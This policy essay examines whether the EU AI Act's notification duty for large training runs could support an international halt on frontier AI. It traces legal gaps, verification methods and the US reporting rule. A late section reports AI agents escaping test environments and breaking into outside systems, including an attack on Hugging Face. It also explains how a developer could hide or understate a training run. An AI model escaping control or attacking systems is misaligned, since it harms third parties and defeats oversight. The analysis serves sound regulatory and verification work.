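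Suppose Larkspur trains a third model, Kestrel, with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and never sells it. If Kestrel answers support questions from Wren's customers, it is essential to a service. If it ranks applicants for jobs in Larkspur's Dublin office, it affects people's rights. But if Kestrel only searches for better ways to train the next model, it probably does neither, and Larkspur can argue that it has nothing to notify. That argument would be weaker if Kestrel also wrote most of the code that keeps Wren running, since Larkspur would then struggle to sell Wren without it.

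Legal writers disagree about how far the Act covers internal use. Pistillo starts from the wording of Article 2, which applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models mentions only placing them on the market. On a strict reading, the Act would never cover a model that only the developer's staff use.

Pistillo considers two ways around this. The first is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use in the developer's own business, as an EU law on deforestation does when it defines commercial activity. He concedes that this would leave hardly any difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service. The second, which he finds more persuasive, relies on Recital 97 to argue that building a model into a system for staff already places the model on the market. A model that does AI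 research needs access to code, data and chips, so its developer will almost always build it into a system. He adds that otherwise the Act would, oddly, cover a company's internal system if it ran on a narrow model but not if it ran on a more powerful general-purpose one.

The argument is good, but the same recital exempts purely internal use, in a sentence that Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The words "in any case" suggest that this exemption takes priority. If so, a company that has built Kestrel into an internal system is still exempt from the duty unless the system is essential to a product or affects people's rights.

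The duty may also miss models used only outside the EU. A company puts a system into service for its own use only if that use is "in the Union", and nobody knows how strictly a court would read those words. Larkspur could let only its Toronto staff use Kestrel. Pistillo points to another clause, which covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, such as research results that Larkspur sends to Dublin. But that clause covers AI systems, so it may not create a duty to notify the Commission of a model.

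Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. That is sensible advice for a company that wants to avoid a fine, but a government planning a halt needs more certainty about whether the law covers in-house models. Other lawmakers have addressed internal use explicitly. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

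### Two unreleased models from 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Proving theorems doesn't affect anybody's rights. One could call the manuscripts a service to mathematicians, and the Act covers products that companies give away, but OpenAI could reply that publishing a paper isn't providing a service. Some readers were surely in the EU, but the clause on output would at most cover the system that produced the papers, not the model.

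Whether the duty applies would therefore depend mostly on OpenAI's intentions. If OpenAI plans to sell the model in the EU and the model is above the threshold, the company should have notified the Commission, normally before the main training run. If it plans to keep the model for itself, it can fairly argue that it didn't have to notify. The public doesn't know what OpenAI plans, how much compute the model took, or whether the company notified the Commission.

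GPT-6.1 Astra is an easier case. OpenAI planned to release it publicly in October but shelved it after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A company planning a worldwide release presumably plans to sell in the EU, so the duty should have applied during development. Cancelling the release doesn't change whether the duty applied, and the guidelines describe no procedure for withdrawing a notification.

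The Commission may have no separate entry for GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI made it by training GPT-6 Astra further, the guidelines count the two as one model. One notification would then cover both, and the Commission might not learn that a stronger version existed. OpenAI would have had to notify the Commission separately only if GPT-6.1 had its own pre-training run.

For models that a company releases, the gap is mostly a delay. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that the best models inside companies were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. For models that a company never releases, the gap may be permanent, and this is the most serious omission for a halt. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect it to come from AI systems that improve their successors, and a company can do all of that work without any customers. The Code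 of Practice partly addresses this by requiring signatories to describe in their model reports how they have used a model to develop others, but they write these reports only for models that the duties already cover.

### Models kept off the EU market

A developer can also avoid the duty by keeping its model out of the EU, but having no European customers of its own isn't enough. Suppose Larkspur sells Wren only in North America, and a Boston company builds Wren into a legal research tool and sells the tool in Germany. Under the European Commission's guidelines, Wren is then on the EU market, and Larkspur is its provider.

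Larkspur can prevent this if it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU. The Boston company then becomes Wren's provider and has to notify the Commission. This rule ensures that someone is responsible for a model that reaches European customers, but it produces a poor record of training. The Boston company didn't train Wren and may not know how many parameters it has, how much data it was trained on or what chips Larkspur used. It might not even know that the training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Any notification would also come long after the training run had ended.

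If no such product reaches the EU, nobody has to file. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) presents the exclusion as a way to decide which company is the provider, and for a product regulator that is all it does. A Chinese company that serves only Chinese customers, or an American one that serves only American companies, can train at any scale without having to notify the Commission.

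The duty to notify does not depend on where the chips are. Larkspur could rent a data centre in Finland, train Wren there, sell it only in Canada and still have no duty to notify. That gap is odd from the point of view of a halt, because an EU country could physically stop a training run in Finland.

For now, the loss of European customers is a strong reason not to use this exclusion. A company with large sales in Europe won't give them up to avoid a two-page form, but it might to avoid the more expensive duties that come with the form. A developer that believed it was close to superintelligence would care even less about losing a year's sales in Europe.

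### Military models and scientific research

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. If Larkspur sells Wren to the public as well as to a defence ministry, the use isn't exclusive and Wren stays in the Commission's record. The article mentions only AI systems, while the exclusions for research mention both systems and models, so a lawyer could argue that a military model isn't itself excluded. This would rarely change the result, because an army that trains a model for itself doesn't place it on the market.

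The gap for military models may be the hardest to close. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so EU lawmakers couldn't simply amend the Act to cover military training. If governments agreed to halt frontier training, military projects would be among the most important to record, because states can pay for very large training runs and have practice keeping military work secret. If the United States and China agreed to such a halt, each would worry about the other's defence laboratories at least as much as about its companies.

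Article 2(6) excludes only systems or models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this strictly, because Recital 25 keeps any other system used for research under the Act. The recital also treats research aimed at a product separately.

The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's rules on chemicals. Those rules treat work as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, and as product research if, for example, it scales up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, an AI experiment would count as science if it were small, controlled and not meant to improve a product. Pistillo's examples include models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the fault, and small models built to make their inner workings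 easier to understand. Methods for using chips more efficiently would count as product research.

Under this test, a run of 10^26 FLOP would hardly ever count as science. But Pistillo also gives the main objection, that some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. If size doesn't matter, the answer depends entirely on purpose, which a company can change without changing anything on its computers. A finding about how models learn may begin as science and become part of a product's training method months later.

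The exclusion covers systems "or" models, and Pistillo leaves open whether a system built only for science would exempt a general-purpose model inside it. For example, a general-purpose model doing mathematics, like OpenAI's, shouldn't qualify as a model built solely for science, but the system around it might.

The exclusion matters little for most universities, because few could afford a training run near the threshold. It would matter more for a national research centre with a large supercomputer, which could train a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for its own scientists without having to notify the Commission.

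### Models from before August 2025

The 2027 deadline for models already on the EU market also applies to the duty to notify. Companies that were still training or planning a model on 2 August 2025 got no extension, and the Commission expected them to notify by mid-August 2025. As Arab 48 points out, a model's release date and type can therefore matter more than its developer.

Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the newest from about mid-2025, so the extension probably gives developers until 2027 to notify most of those on the EU market. Even a complete record in late 2026 could therefore contain the models from the past year and almost none of the well-known earlier ones.

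The gap may also extend to newer versions of older models. The guidelines apply the 2027 deadline to an older model "throughout" its lifecycle, which includes any later training by its developer. Suppose Larkspur released a model called Finch in June 2025, after 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of training, then trained it with another 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, tripling its training compute. Finch might be far more capable, but Larkspur could apparently still wait until August 2027 to notify. The Commission hasn't addressed this case directly, and it might object if a company had changed almost everything about a model except its pre-training.

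This gap will close by itself, so it matters much less than internal use. It would matter if governments agreed on a halt before August 2027, because they would want a list of existing powerful models at the start. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, limits further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP, and inspectors can't easily enforce such a limit on models that nobody has listed.

### Models that another company changes

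Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies someone else's model needs to know the original training compute to tell whether it has become the provider. If it can't be expected to know that figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed value, which for models with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu presents the fixed values as the general rule, but in the guidelines they are only a fallback. A company that relied on the overview would err on the side of caution, because the fixed value is lower than a third of the true figure for any model above 10^25 FLOP.

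Because the rule's limit is a proportion of the original model's training compute, it allows very large modifications of very large models. If a developer trained an open-weight model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, another company could train it with a further 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming its provider, because a third of the original compute is about 1.7 × 10^25. The second company wouldn't have to file anything, even though it would have used more compute than the notification threshold.

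The rule can also miss a model that passes the threshold in two steps. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The second company isn't the provider because it used less than a third of the original compute, and the first doesn't have to count training it neither did nor ordered. Neither company would notify the Commission.

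The Commission calls the one-third rule "indicative", so it could still decide that a smaller modification changed a model enough to make the modifier its provider. It also has to decide who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API. The guidelines suggest looking at who controls the model's parameters, which would usually be the developer.

The Commission expects few modifications to reach a third of the original compute at present and describes the rule as forward-looking. That is reasonable, since a company with 10^25 FLOP to spare has usually trained its own model. But if governments halted new pre-training runs, companies would have a strong reason to use their chips to improve existing models, and a record of modifications would need to start far below a third of the original compute. The fallback value is 33 times MIRI's limit.

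### Models below the threshold or outside the definition

A model can be dangerous even if it is small and cannot write text. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. Given partial information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function, ESM3 fills in the rest, so a biologist can describe a function and get a candidate protein that performs it.

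ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the larger two are available only through an API with safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues report that the smallest was trained on 771 billion tokens using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold. That can hardly be right, because by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, a 1.4-billion-parameter model would need only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP to process that much data once. A 98-billion-parameter model would need about 4.5 × 10^23, which is much closer, so the figure probably belongs to the largest version.

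The correction weakens the claim that even the smallest ESM3 is ten times above the 10^23 FLOP the Commission looks for in a general-purpose model. The largest version is still that far above it, but it fails the other half of the Commission's test, the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. According to the guidelines, models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Their examples of models that are too narrow include one trained specifically on weather patterns or physical systems.

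Qureshi and colleagues think the law itself is less clear. The Act requires "significant generality" without defining it, and ESM3 performs several different tasks, though all within biology. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Annex XIII, the list of criteria for designation, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests the drafters had such models in mind. The guidelines also allow for a model that fails the usual test but is "exceptionally" general.

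The obvious remedy is for the Commission to designate AI models for biology that fall below the threshold. It can only designate general-purpose models, though, so it would first have to accept that versatility within biology is enough to make a model general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues recommend this as the easiest short-term solution, along with revising the guidelines, which the Commission can do without Parliament or the Council. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission can designate models that aren't general-purpose, and using other EU laws, such as export controls on goods with military uses.

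A second obstacle is that designation requires comparing a model with the most advanced general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues criticise Annex XIII because its wider criteria remain tied to this comparison. It is hard to say what would count as an equivalent ability in a model that designs proteins but can't answer a question in English.

The case for regulating ESM3 is uncertain. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, but they say these ratings are subjective and that they haven't tested them. They also cite researchers who doubt that current biological models add much to the danger.

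A protein model is an unlikely route to superintelligence, so a halt wouldn't need a record of ESM3. Excluding whole types of model matters more for larger training runs. A company might claim that a run of 10^26 FLOP on thousands of chips was for weather forecasting. From outside the data centre, that run could look much like one for a language model, and the Act wouldn't require the company to notify anyone of it. A registry for a halt would have to record every run of that size and establish afterwards what the company was training.

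Small language models made capable by distillation and better algorithms are a more direct problem. The Commission can designate them without stretching the definition of a general-purpose model, but usually only after training is over.

### The coverage test

The duty works reasonably well for identifying which companies train frontier models. The best-known developers sell in Europe, and one model above the threshold is enough to put each of them in the Commission's record. Officials then know which companies to ask about later models.

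The duty probably covers most of the frontier models that people in Europe use, but it is a much worse record of training runs, which a halt also needs. It may not apply to a company's internal research models, and it does not apply to military projects or to models for customers outside the EU. The duty fails the coverage test because a developer can legally stay out of the record, and the developers with the strongest reasons to do so are the ones a halt would most need to find.

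Coverage would also get worse once a halt began. The duty depends on a company placing its model on the EU market, or planning to. If governments banned the release of more powerful models, law-abiding companies would have none to sell, and anyone still training one would do so in secret, for their own use or for a government. Article 52 would then apply to almost none of the training runs the halt was meant to prevent.

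## How would the Commission know if a notification were missing or false?

Every figure in a notification comes from the developer. Larkspur's engineers estimate Wren's training compute, its lawyers file the estimate, and no cloud company, auditor or chip supplier has to confirm it. If Larkspur doesn't file, the European Commission starts without even that estimate.

Under the present law, a false figure matters less than a missing filing. If Larkspur reported 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for Wren instead of 2.3 × 10^25, it would have the same duties and officials would still know about the model. The lower figure would help only if Larkspur also asked for an exemption. To escape the duties altogether, the company would have to claim a total below 10^25, and then it wouldn't file. Suppose, then, that Larkspur launches Wren in the EU without filing and, if asked, says that the model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

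### Questions to the company

The Commission's most direct check is to ask the provider for information. Article 91, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, lets it request the documentation that providers must keep, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. Mondaq describes this as a power to check Articles 53 and 55, which deal with documentation and systemic risk. But the wording covers compliance with the whole Act, so it also allows questions about a missing notification.

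A well-designed request could expose Larkspur's false compute total. If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, then 10,000 of them running for 54 days would use about 18 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the same chips would use only about 6 gigawatt-hours. If Larkspur's documentation gave the true energy figure alongside the false compute figure, an official could ask what the other 12 gigawatt-hours were for.

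Larkspur could reply that it spent two-thirds of the electricity on exploratory experiments, which don't count towards the threshold. To disprove this, the Commission would need records of the individual jobs on the cluster, which Larkspur itself keeps. Larkspur also supplies the energy figure, so a careful cheat would lower that too. The cloud company or electricity supplier could contradict Larkspur, but Article 91 lets the Commission question only the provider of the model.

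According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, ignores a request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Larkspur might blame a missed filing on carelessness, but it would struggle to explain a false written answer that way. An honest estimate within the guidelines' 30% margin would presumably not count as an intentional or negligent breach.

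The Commission also has years to discover a missing or false notification. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which sets out how the Commission evaluates models and conducts penalty cases, gives it five years to impose a fine. The period starts when the breach ends, and each request for information restarts it, up to ten years in total, not counting time in court. This is a deterrent for a company that expects to be selling models in 2031, but it doesn't help a government trying to halt a training run this month.

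### Access to the model

If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can examine the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office must first consult the AI Board, and can then check the provider's compliance or investigate the risks of a model already classed as posing systemic risk.

The implementing regulation makes this power stronger than the Act's wording suggests. The Commission can ask for the model's parameters, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, including any level of access the company's own employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logging so the company can't see which tests the evaluators run.

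With access to Wren's parameters, evaluators could count all 250 billion. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, Larkspur's claim of 8 × 10^24 FLOP implies about 5 trillion tokens of training data. The true number was 15 trillion, but evaluators couldn't determine that from the parameters. They could instead compare Wren's test scores with those of other models. Epoch AI's estimates by that method were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and Larkspur has understated its compute by a factor of 2.9, so the result would justify more questions but prove little.

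The regulation refers to the infrastructure that hosts the model, which is not necessarily the cluster that trained it. Mondaq also describes a power under Article 75a to inspect premises and interview people, but only for certain AI systems, such as those a company builds on its own model. On that account, officials could inspect Larkspur's offices to investigate its chatbot, but not to investigate how the underlying model was trained.

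The Commission is building up its technical staff and equipment, mainly to test how models behave. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German trade news report, it is setting up secure environments where it can examine the most advanced models itself. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become its Lead Scientific Adviser. The Commission can also hire independent experts, but in judging their independence it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. People who can test frontier models often work with the companies that make them, so this rule may leave the Commission with far fewer experts to choose from.

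### Experts and insiders

All of this assumes that someone at the Commission already suspects Larkspur. The suspicion could come from the scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90 of the Act (reproduced in RGPD's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*), the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The second ground covers a model over the threshold whose provider hasn't notified the Commission.

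An alert needs the votes of at least half the panel plus one, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. With 60 members, that is 31 people, a high threshold for a suspicion about one company's electricity use. The panel can't question a provider directly, but it can ask the Commission to send questions. Its members would have to rely on their professional knowledge and public information.

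An employee of Larkspur would know much more. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels the AI Office has opened, some much more useful than others for reporting a missing or false notification.

- The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.
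- The complaints tool is open to any individual or organisation, but it excludes the duties on general-purpose models.
- The channel for firms that build on someone else's model covers suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The duty to notify is in Article 52.

A Portuguese software firm that suspects Wren is over the threshold therefore has no form that clearly fits, but it could write to the AI Office, which would probably read the letter.

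The whistleblower tool is the best check the Commission has on a hidden training run. Training a frontier model takes dozens of engineers who know roughly how many chips they used and for how long, and a message from any one of them would be enough to justify an Article 91 request. The tool only works if one of them hears about it, cares about an EU filing and accepts the risk. The AI Office can keep a whistleblower's name confidential, but it can do little for an engineer in Toronto or Shenzhen whose employer finds out anyway.

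### The requests of August 2026 and what followed

The AI Office first used Article 91 within a month of getting the power. Mätzler dates the requests for information to 24 August 2026 and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) ("After a series of incidents, the EU demands information from dozens of companies") reports that Commissioner Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

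Accounts also differ on the number of recipients. Mondaq reports more than 30 for the requests on copyright and training data alone. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* ("The European Union wants to tighten supervision of artificial intelligence"), Virkkunen says about 10 companies were asked about safety and about 20 about copyright. That total of about 30 fits Boursorama's report of more than 30 companies across both subjects. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

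The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring of models after release. The copyright questions asked for summaries of training data. No published account of either set mentions notification or training compute. The closest reference is Mätzler's remark that the AI Office expects providers to have checked by now whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

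Under Article 91, which covers models, a provider must answer the Commission's request for information, even though the documents were titled "Simple request for information". The article says the provider "shall supply the information requested", and the Commission can fine it for failing to. Under the rules for AI systems, as Mondaq explains them, a company need not answer a simple request, though it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply.

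A second round of questions concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the questions on 14 October. The Commission had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* ("EU demands information from OpenAI and Anthropic").

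Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on Friday 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) ("Brussels questions OpenAI and Anthropic again about AI incidents"), she said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

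This is the best evidence so far of how much the Commission knows about what happens inside AI companies, and it isn't encouraging. The duty to report serious incidents resembles the duty to notify, since both rely on the company to come forward. Hugging Face, as the victim of an incident, had every reason to speak up. The press may never hear of an unreported training run, because there is no victim to reveal it.

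The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026) ("Europe will investigate OpenAI and Anthropic after the agents' hacks"). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

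No penalty or public dispute over a missed notification had come to light by December 2026. Every company may have filed on time, or nobody may have checked. The European Commission may also have settled some cases in private, since it prefers to start with informal compliance dialogues and use its formal powers when those fall short.

The October questions revived the legal argument over whether the Act applies before a model is on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* ("European Commission opens inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI"), a Commission official said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during the test phase unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. If officials take the same view of training, they are unlikely to send questions about a run in progress, even though their own guidelines call for a notification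 before it starts.

### Estimates by outsiders

Researchers outside the companies regularly estimate training compute, and the Commission or its panel could compare those estimates with the notifications. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP is the best-known example. Outside researchers use the same methods as developers but have to guess some of the inputs.

Published details give the best estimates of training compute. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, and if the developer's technical report gives the number of training tokens, they can estimate the compute by multiplication. If a company offers its model only through an API and publishes neither number, outsiders have to estimate compute from the hardware used or the cost of training.

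Suppose a newspaper reports that Larkspur rents 10,000 H100s. An outsider doesn't know how long Larkspur's training run lasted, how many of the chips it used or how efficiently they worked. If the run took between 30 and 90 days, on between half and all of the chips, at between 35% and 50% of peak speed, the total could be from 4.5 × 10^24 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The highest estimate is more than eight times the lowest, and the legal threshold lies between them.

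The cost method is no better. Suppose Larkspur's finance chief tells investors that Wren cost $30 million. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and 50% utilisation, that would buy about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But if a third of the money went on salaries and failed experiments, and the rental price was $4, it would buy only about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

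Outside estimates of training compute are least accurate for the companies that matter most to a registry. Epoch AI, for example, couldn't estimate it for several models from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can estimate compute accurately for a small company that publishes its methods, but they can only guess for a large one that publishes nothing. If a developer never releases a model, they don't even have test scores to work from.

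Such estimates could still start an inquiry. The panel needs only a reason to suspect, and to send questions the Commission needs only a legal basis and a purpose. An estimate of 2 × 10^25 with a wide margin would be weak evidence in court, but it is a good enough reason to ask Larkspur for its token count.

### Checks proposed for AI agreements

People who design treaties on AI assume that a country may lie, so their methods don't depend on the developer's account. One of the most influential proposals, Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), has three parts. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.)

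1. Each AI chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that identifies the parameters without disclosing them.
2. The developer keeps enough records of each training run to prove how it produced those parameters. Inspectors take fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer must match each one to a run. They can repeat small parts of the training to check the match.
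3. Governments track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can collect a large number that inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. Suppose a company has 100,000 registered chips and uses 10,000 of them for a secret run. If inspectors pick 50 chips at random, the chance of missing the run is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If the company uses only 1,000 chips, the chance of missing it rises to 60%, and inspectors would have to check about 300 chips to reduce that to 5%. But 1,000 H100s would need nearly eight months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so inspectors could come back several times. These odds hold only if the register of chips is complete, which is why Shavit's proposal needs the third part.

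In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart survey a wider set of methods. They find that many of the ideal technical solutions aren't feasible yet, but argue that more intrusive access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. An agreement could therefore begin before the special chips exist, if governments let each other's inspectors in.

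*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, so if one layer fails, another may catch the violation. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them, and the paper also warns that whoever controls such monitoring could abuse it.

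| Method | What it could show about an unreported run | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the developer | Whether its figures for chips, energy and compute agree | In force in the EU since August 2026 |
| Tests of the model | Whether it is stronger than its declared compute suggests | In force in the EU, for models the Act covers |
| Whistleblower channel | That the run exists, and roughly how large it is | In force in the EU |
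| Estimates by outsiders | Whether a known model is probably over the threshold | Researchers do this unofficially |
| Register and tracking of AI chips | Who has enough hardware for such a run | Proposal |
| Reports by data-centre operators | Which customer used how much computation | Proposal |
| Inspection of data centres | What a cluster is doing now | Proposal for model training |
| Fingerprints on chips, matched to training records | What the chips have trained in the past | Proposal that needs further research |

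The EU's existing checks rely on people and on the company's cooperation, and none of them starts from the hardware. A hidden training run leaves its clearest traces in the hardware, because training a frontier model requires thousands of chips, a building and a great deal of electricity.

The duty partly passes the verification test. If a model is on the EU market and its company responds to the Commission, the Commission can check an entry fairly thoroughly, though it will still depend on the company's records. It has no systematic way to search for missing entries, which matters more for a halt than checking existing ones.

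### Whether the Commission could stop a run

Suppose the whistleblower writes in while Wren is still training, and the Commission believes her. The Commission's strongest orders are in Article 93. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it may request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The first of these doesn't mention Article 52, so the natural response to a missed notification is to designate the model and fine the company.

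If Larkspur had to withdraw Wren from the EU market, it would keep the parameters, the chips and its Canadian customers, and could continue training the model. If it had already released Wren for download, other people would still have their copies.

An order to reduce a risk comes closer, since pausing a run is one way to do that. But the Commission would first have to evaluate the model, which means consulting the AI Board, setting Larkspur a deadline for giving access, and testing a half-trained model. A company with 200,000 chips running at 50% of peak speed could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than 12 days.

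The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act faster. In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order interim measures before it opens a case, "including" keeping a model off the market. The word "including" leaves room for other measures, and a bold official might try to order a company to stop training. Such an order would require an apparent breach of the Act. Larkspur appears to have committed one by hiding Wren, but a company that files on time and then openly trains an alarming model may not have breached anything.

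The remaining pressure is financial, and it is strong for companies with European customers. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a fine. Most large AI companies would probably pause a training run rather than lose the EU market.

The pressure is weakest on a company with plenty of investors and no sales. Its maximum fine would be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be zero. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs around $110 million, so the fine would add only modestly to the company's expenses.

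The duty gives the Commission real power over sales, but not the power to stop training. Even if Larkspur's chips were in Finland, an Article 93 request would go to Larkspur in Toronto, and neither the building's owner nor the Finnish government would have to act on it.

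## What changes would turn the duty into a registry a halt could use?

For about a year, the US government could require AI companies to report the training runs they were planning and the locations of their largest computing clusters, which the EU notification leaves out. New York and China also keep records of AI developers, though for other purposes.

### The American reporting rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on AI models and computing clusters. Under the order's text on GovInfo, the US government's document archive, companies developing powerful AI models, or showing an intent to, had to report ongoing and planned training, who held the model's parameters, how those parameters were protected, and the results of adversarial tests. Anyone who owned or acquired a large computing cluster had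 to report its location and total computing power. Until Commerce set other limits, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The law generally forbids publishing the answers, so outsiders don't know how many runs or clusters the companies reported.

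That September, Commerce proposed a permanent rule, which Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) summarises. Under the full proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email the department every quarter to report any run or cluster above the thresholds, whether under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer.

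A company that had reported once and then had nothing new to report would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. This would help officials distinguish a company that had stopped training large models from one that had stopped reporting. The EU duty requires no such confirmation.

The American duty also didn't depend on selling anything. The proposal covered US citizens, permanent residents and organisations (including their foreign branches), and anyone in the United States. Universities and research centres counted as companies. If Kestrel, Larkspur's internal research model, had belonged to an American company and taken more than 10^26 operations to train, the company would have had to report it.

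But Commerce's proposed quarterly schedule could miss a fast run. Suppose a company with 200,000 H100s decides on 16 April to start a run of 10^26 operations on 1 May. At 35% utilisation, the run finishes around 18 May, but the company's next report isn't due until 15 July. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company would have to notify the Commission by 30 April, the day before the run starts. The Future of Life Institute, Aguirre's organisation, saw a similar problem with unforeseen system behaviour during development. In its comments on the proposal, it asked Commerce to make companies disclose such behaviour within a week of discovering it.

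The thresholds were high too. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded them, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models. A company with 50,000 H100s at 50% utilisation could reach 10^26 operations in about 46 days without having to report its cluster. It would have to report the run, but officials would have no hardware declaration to compare with that report.

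The order also told Commerce to propose rules for cloud companies with foreign customers. Larkspur, in Toronto, isn't a US company, so it wouldn't have had to report a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in a rented data centre in Texas. Its American cloud provider would have had to report the run and Larkspur's name to Commerce, even if Larkspur had rented the chips through a foreign reseller. The AI Act has no similar requirement for cloud companies.

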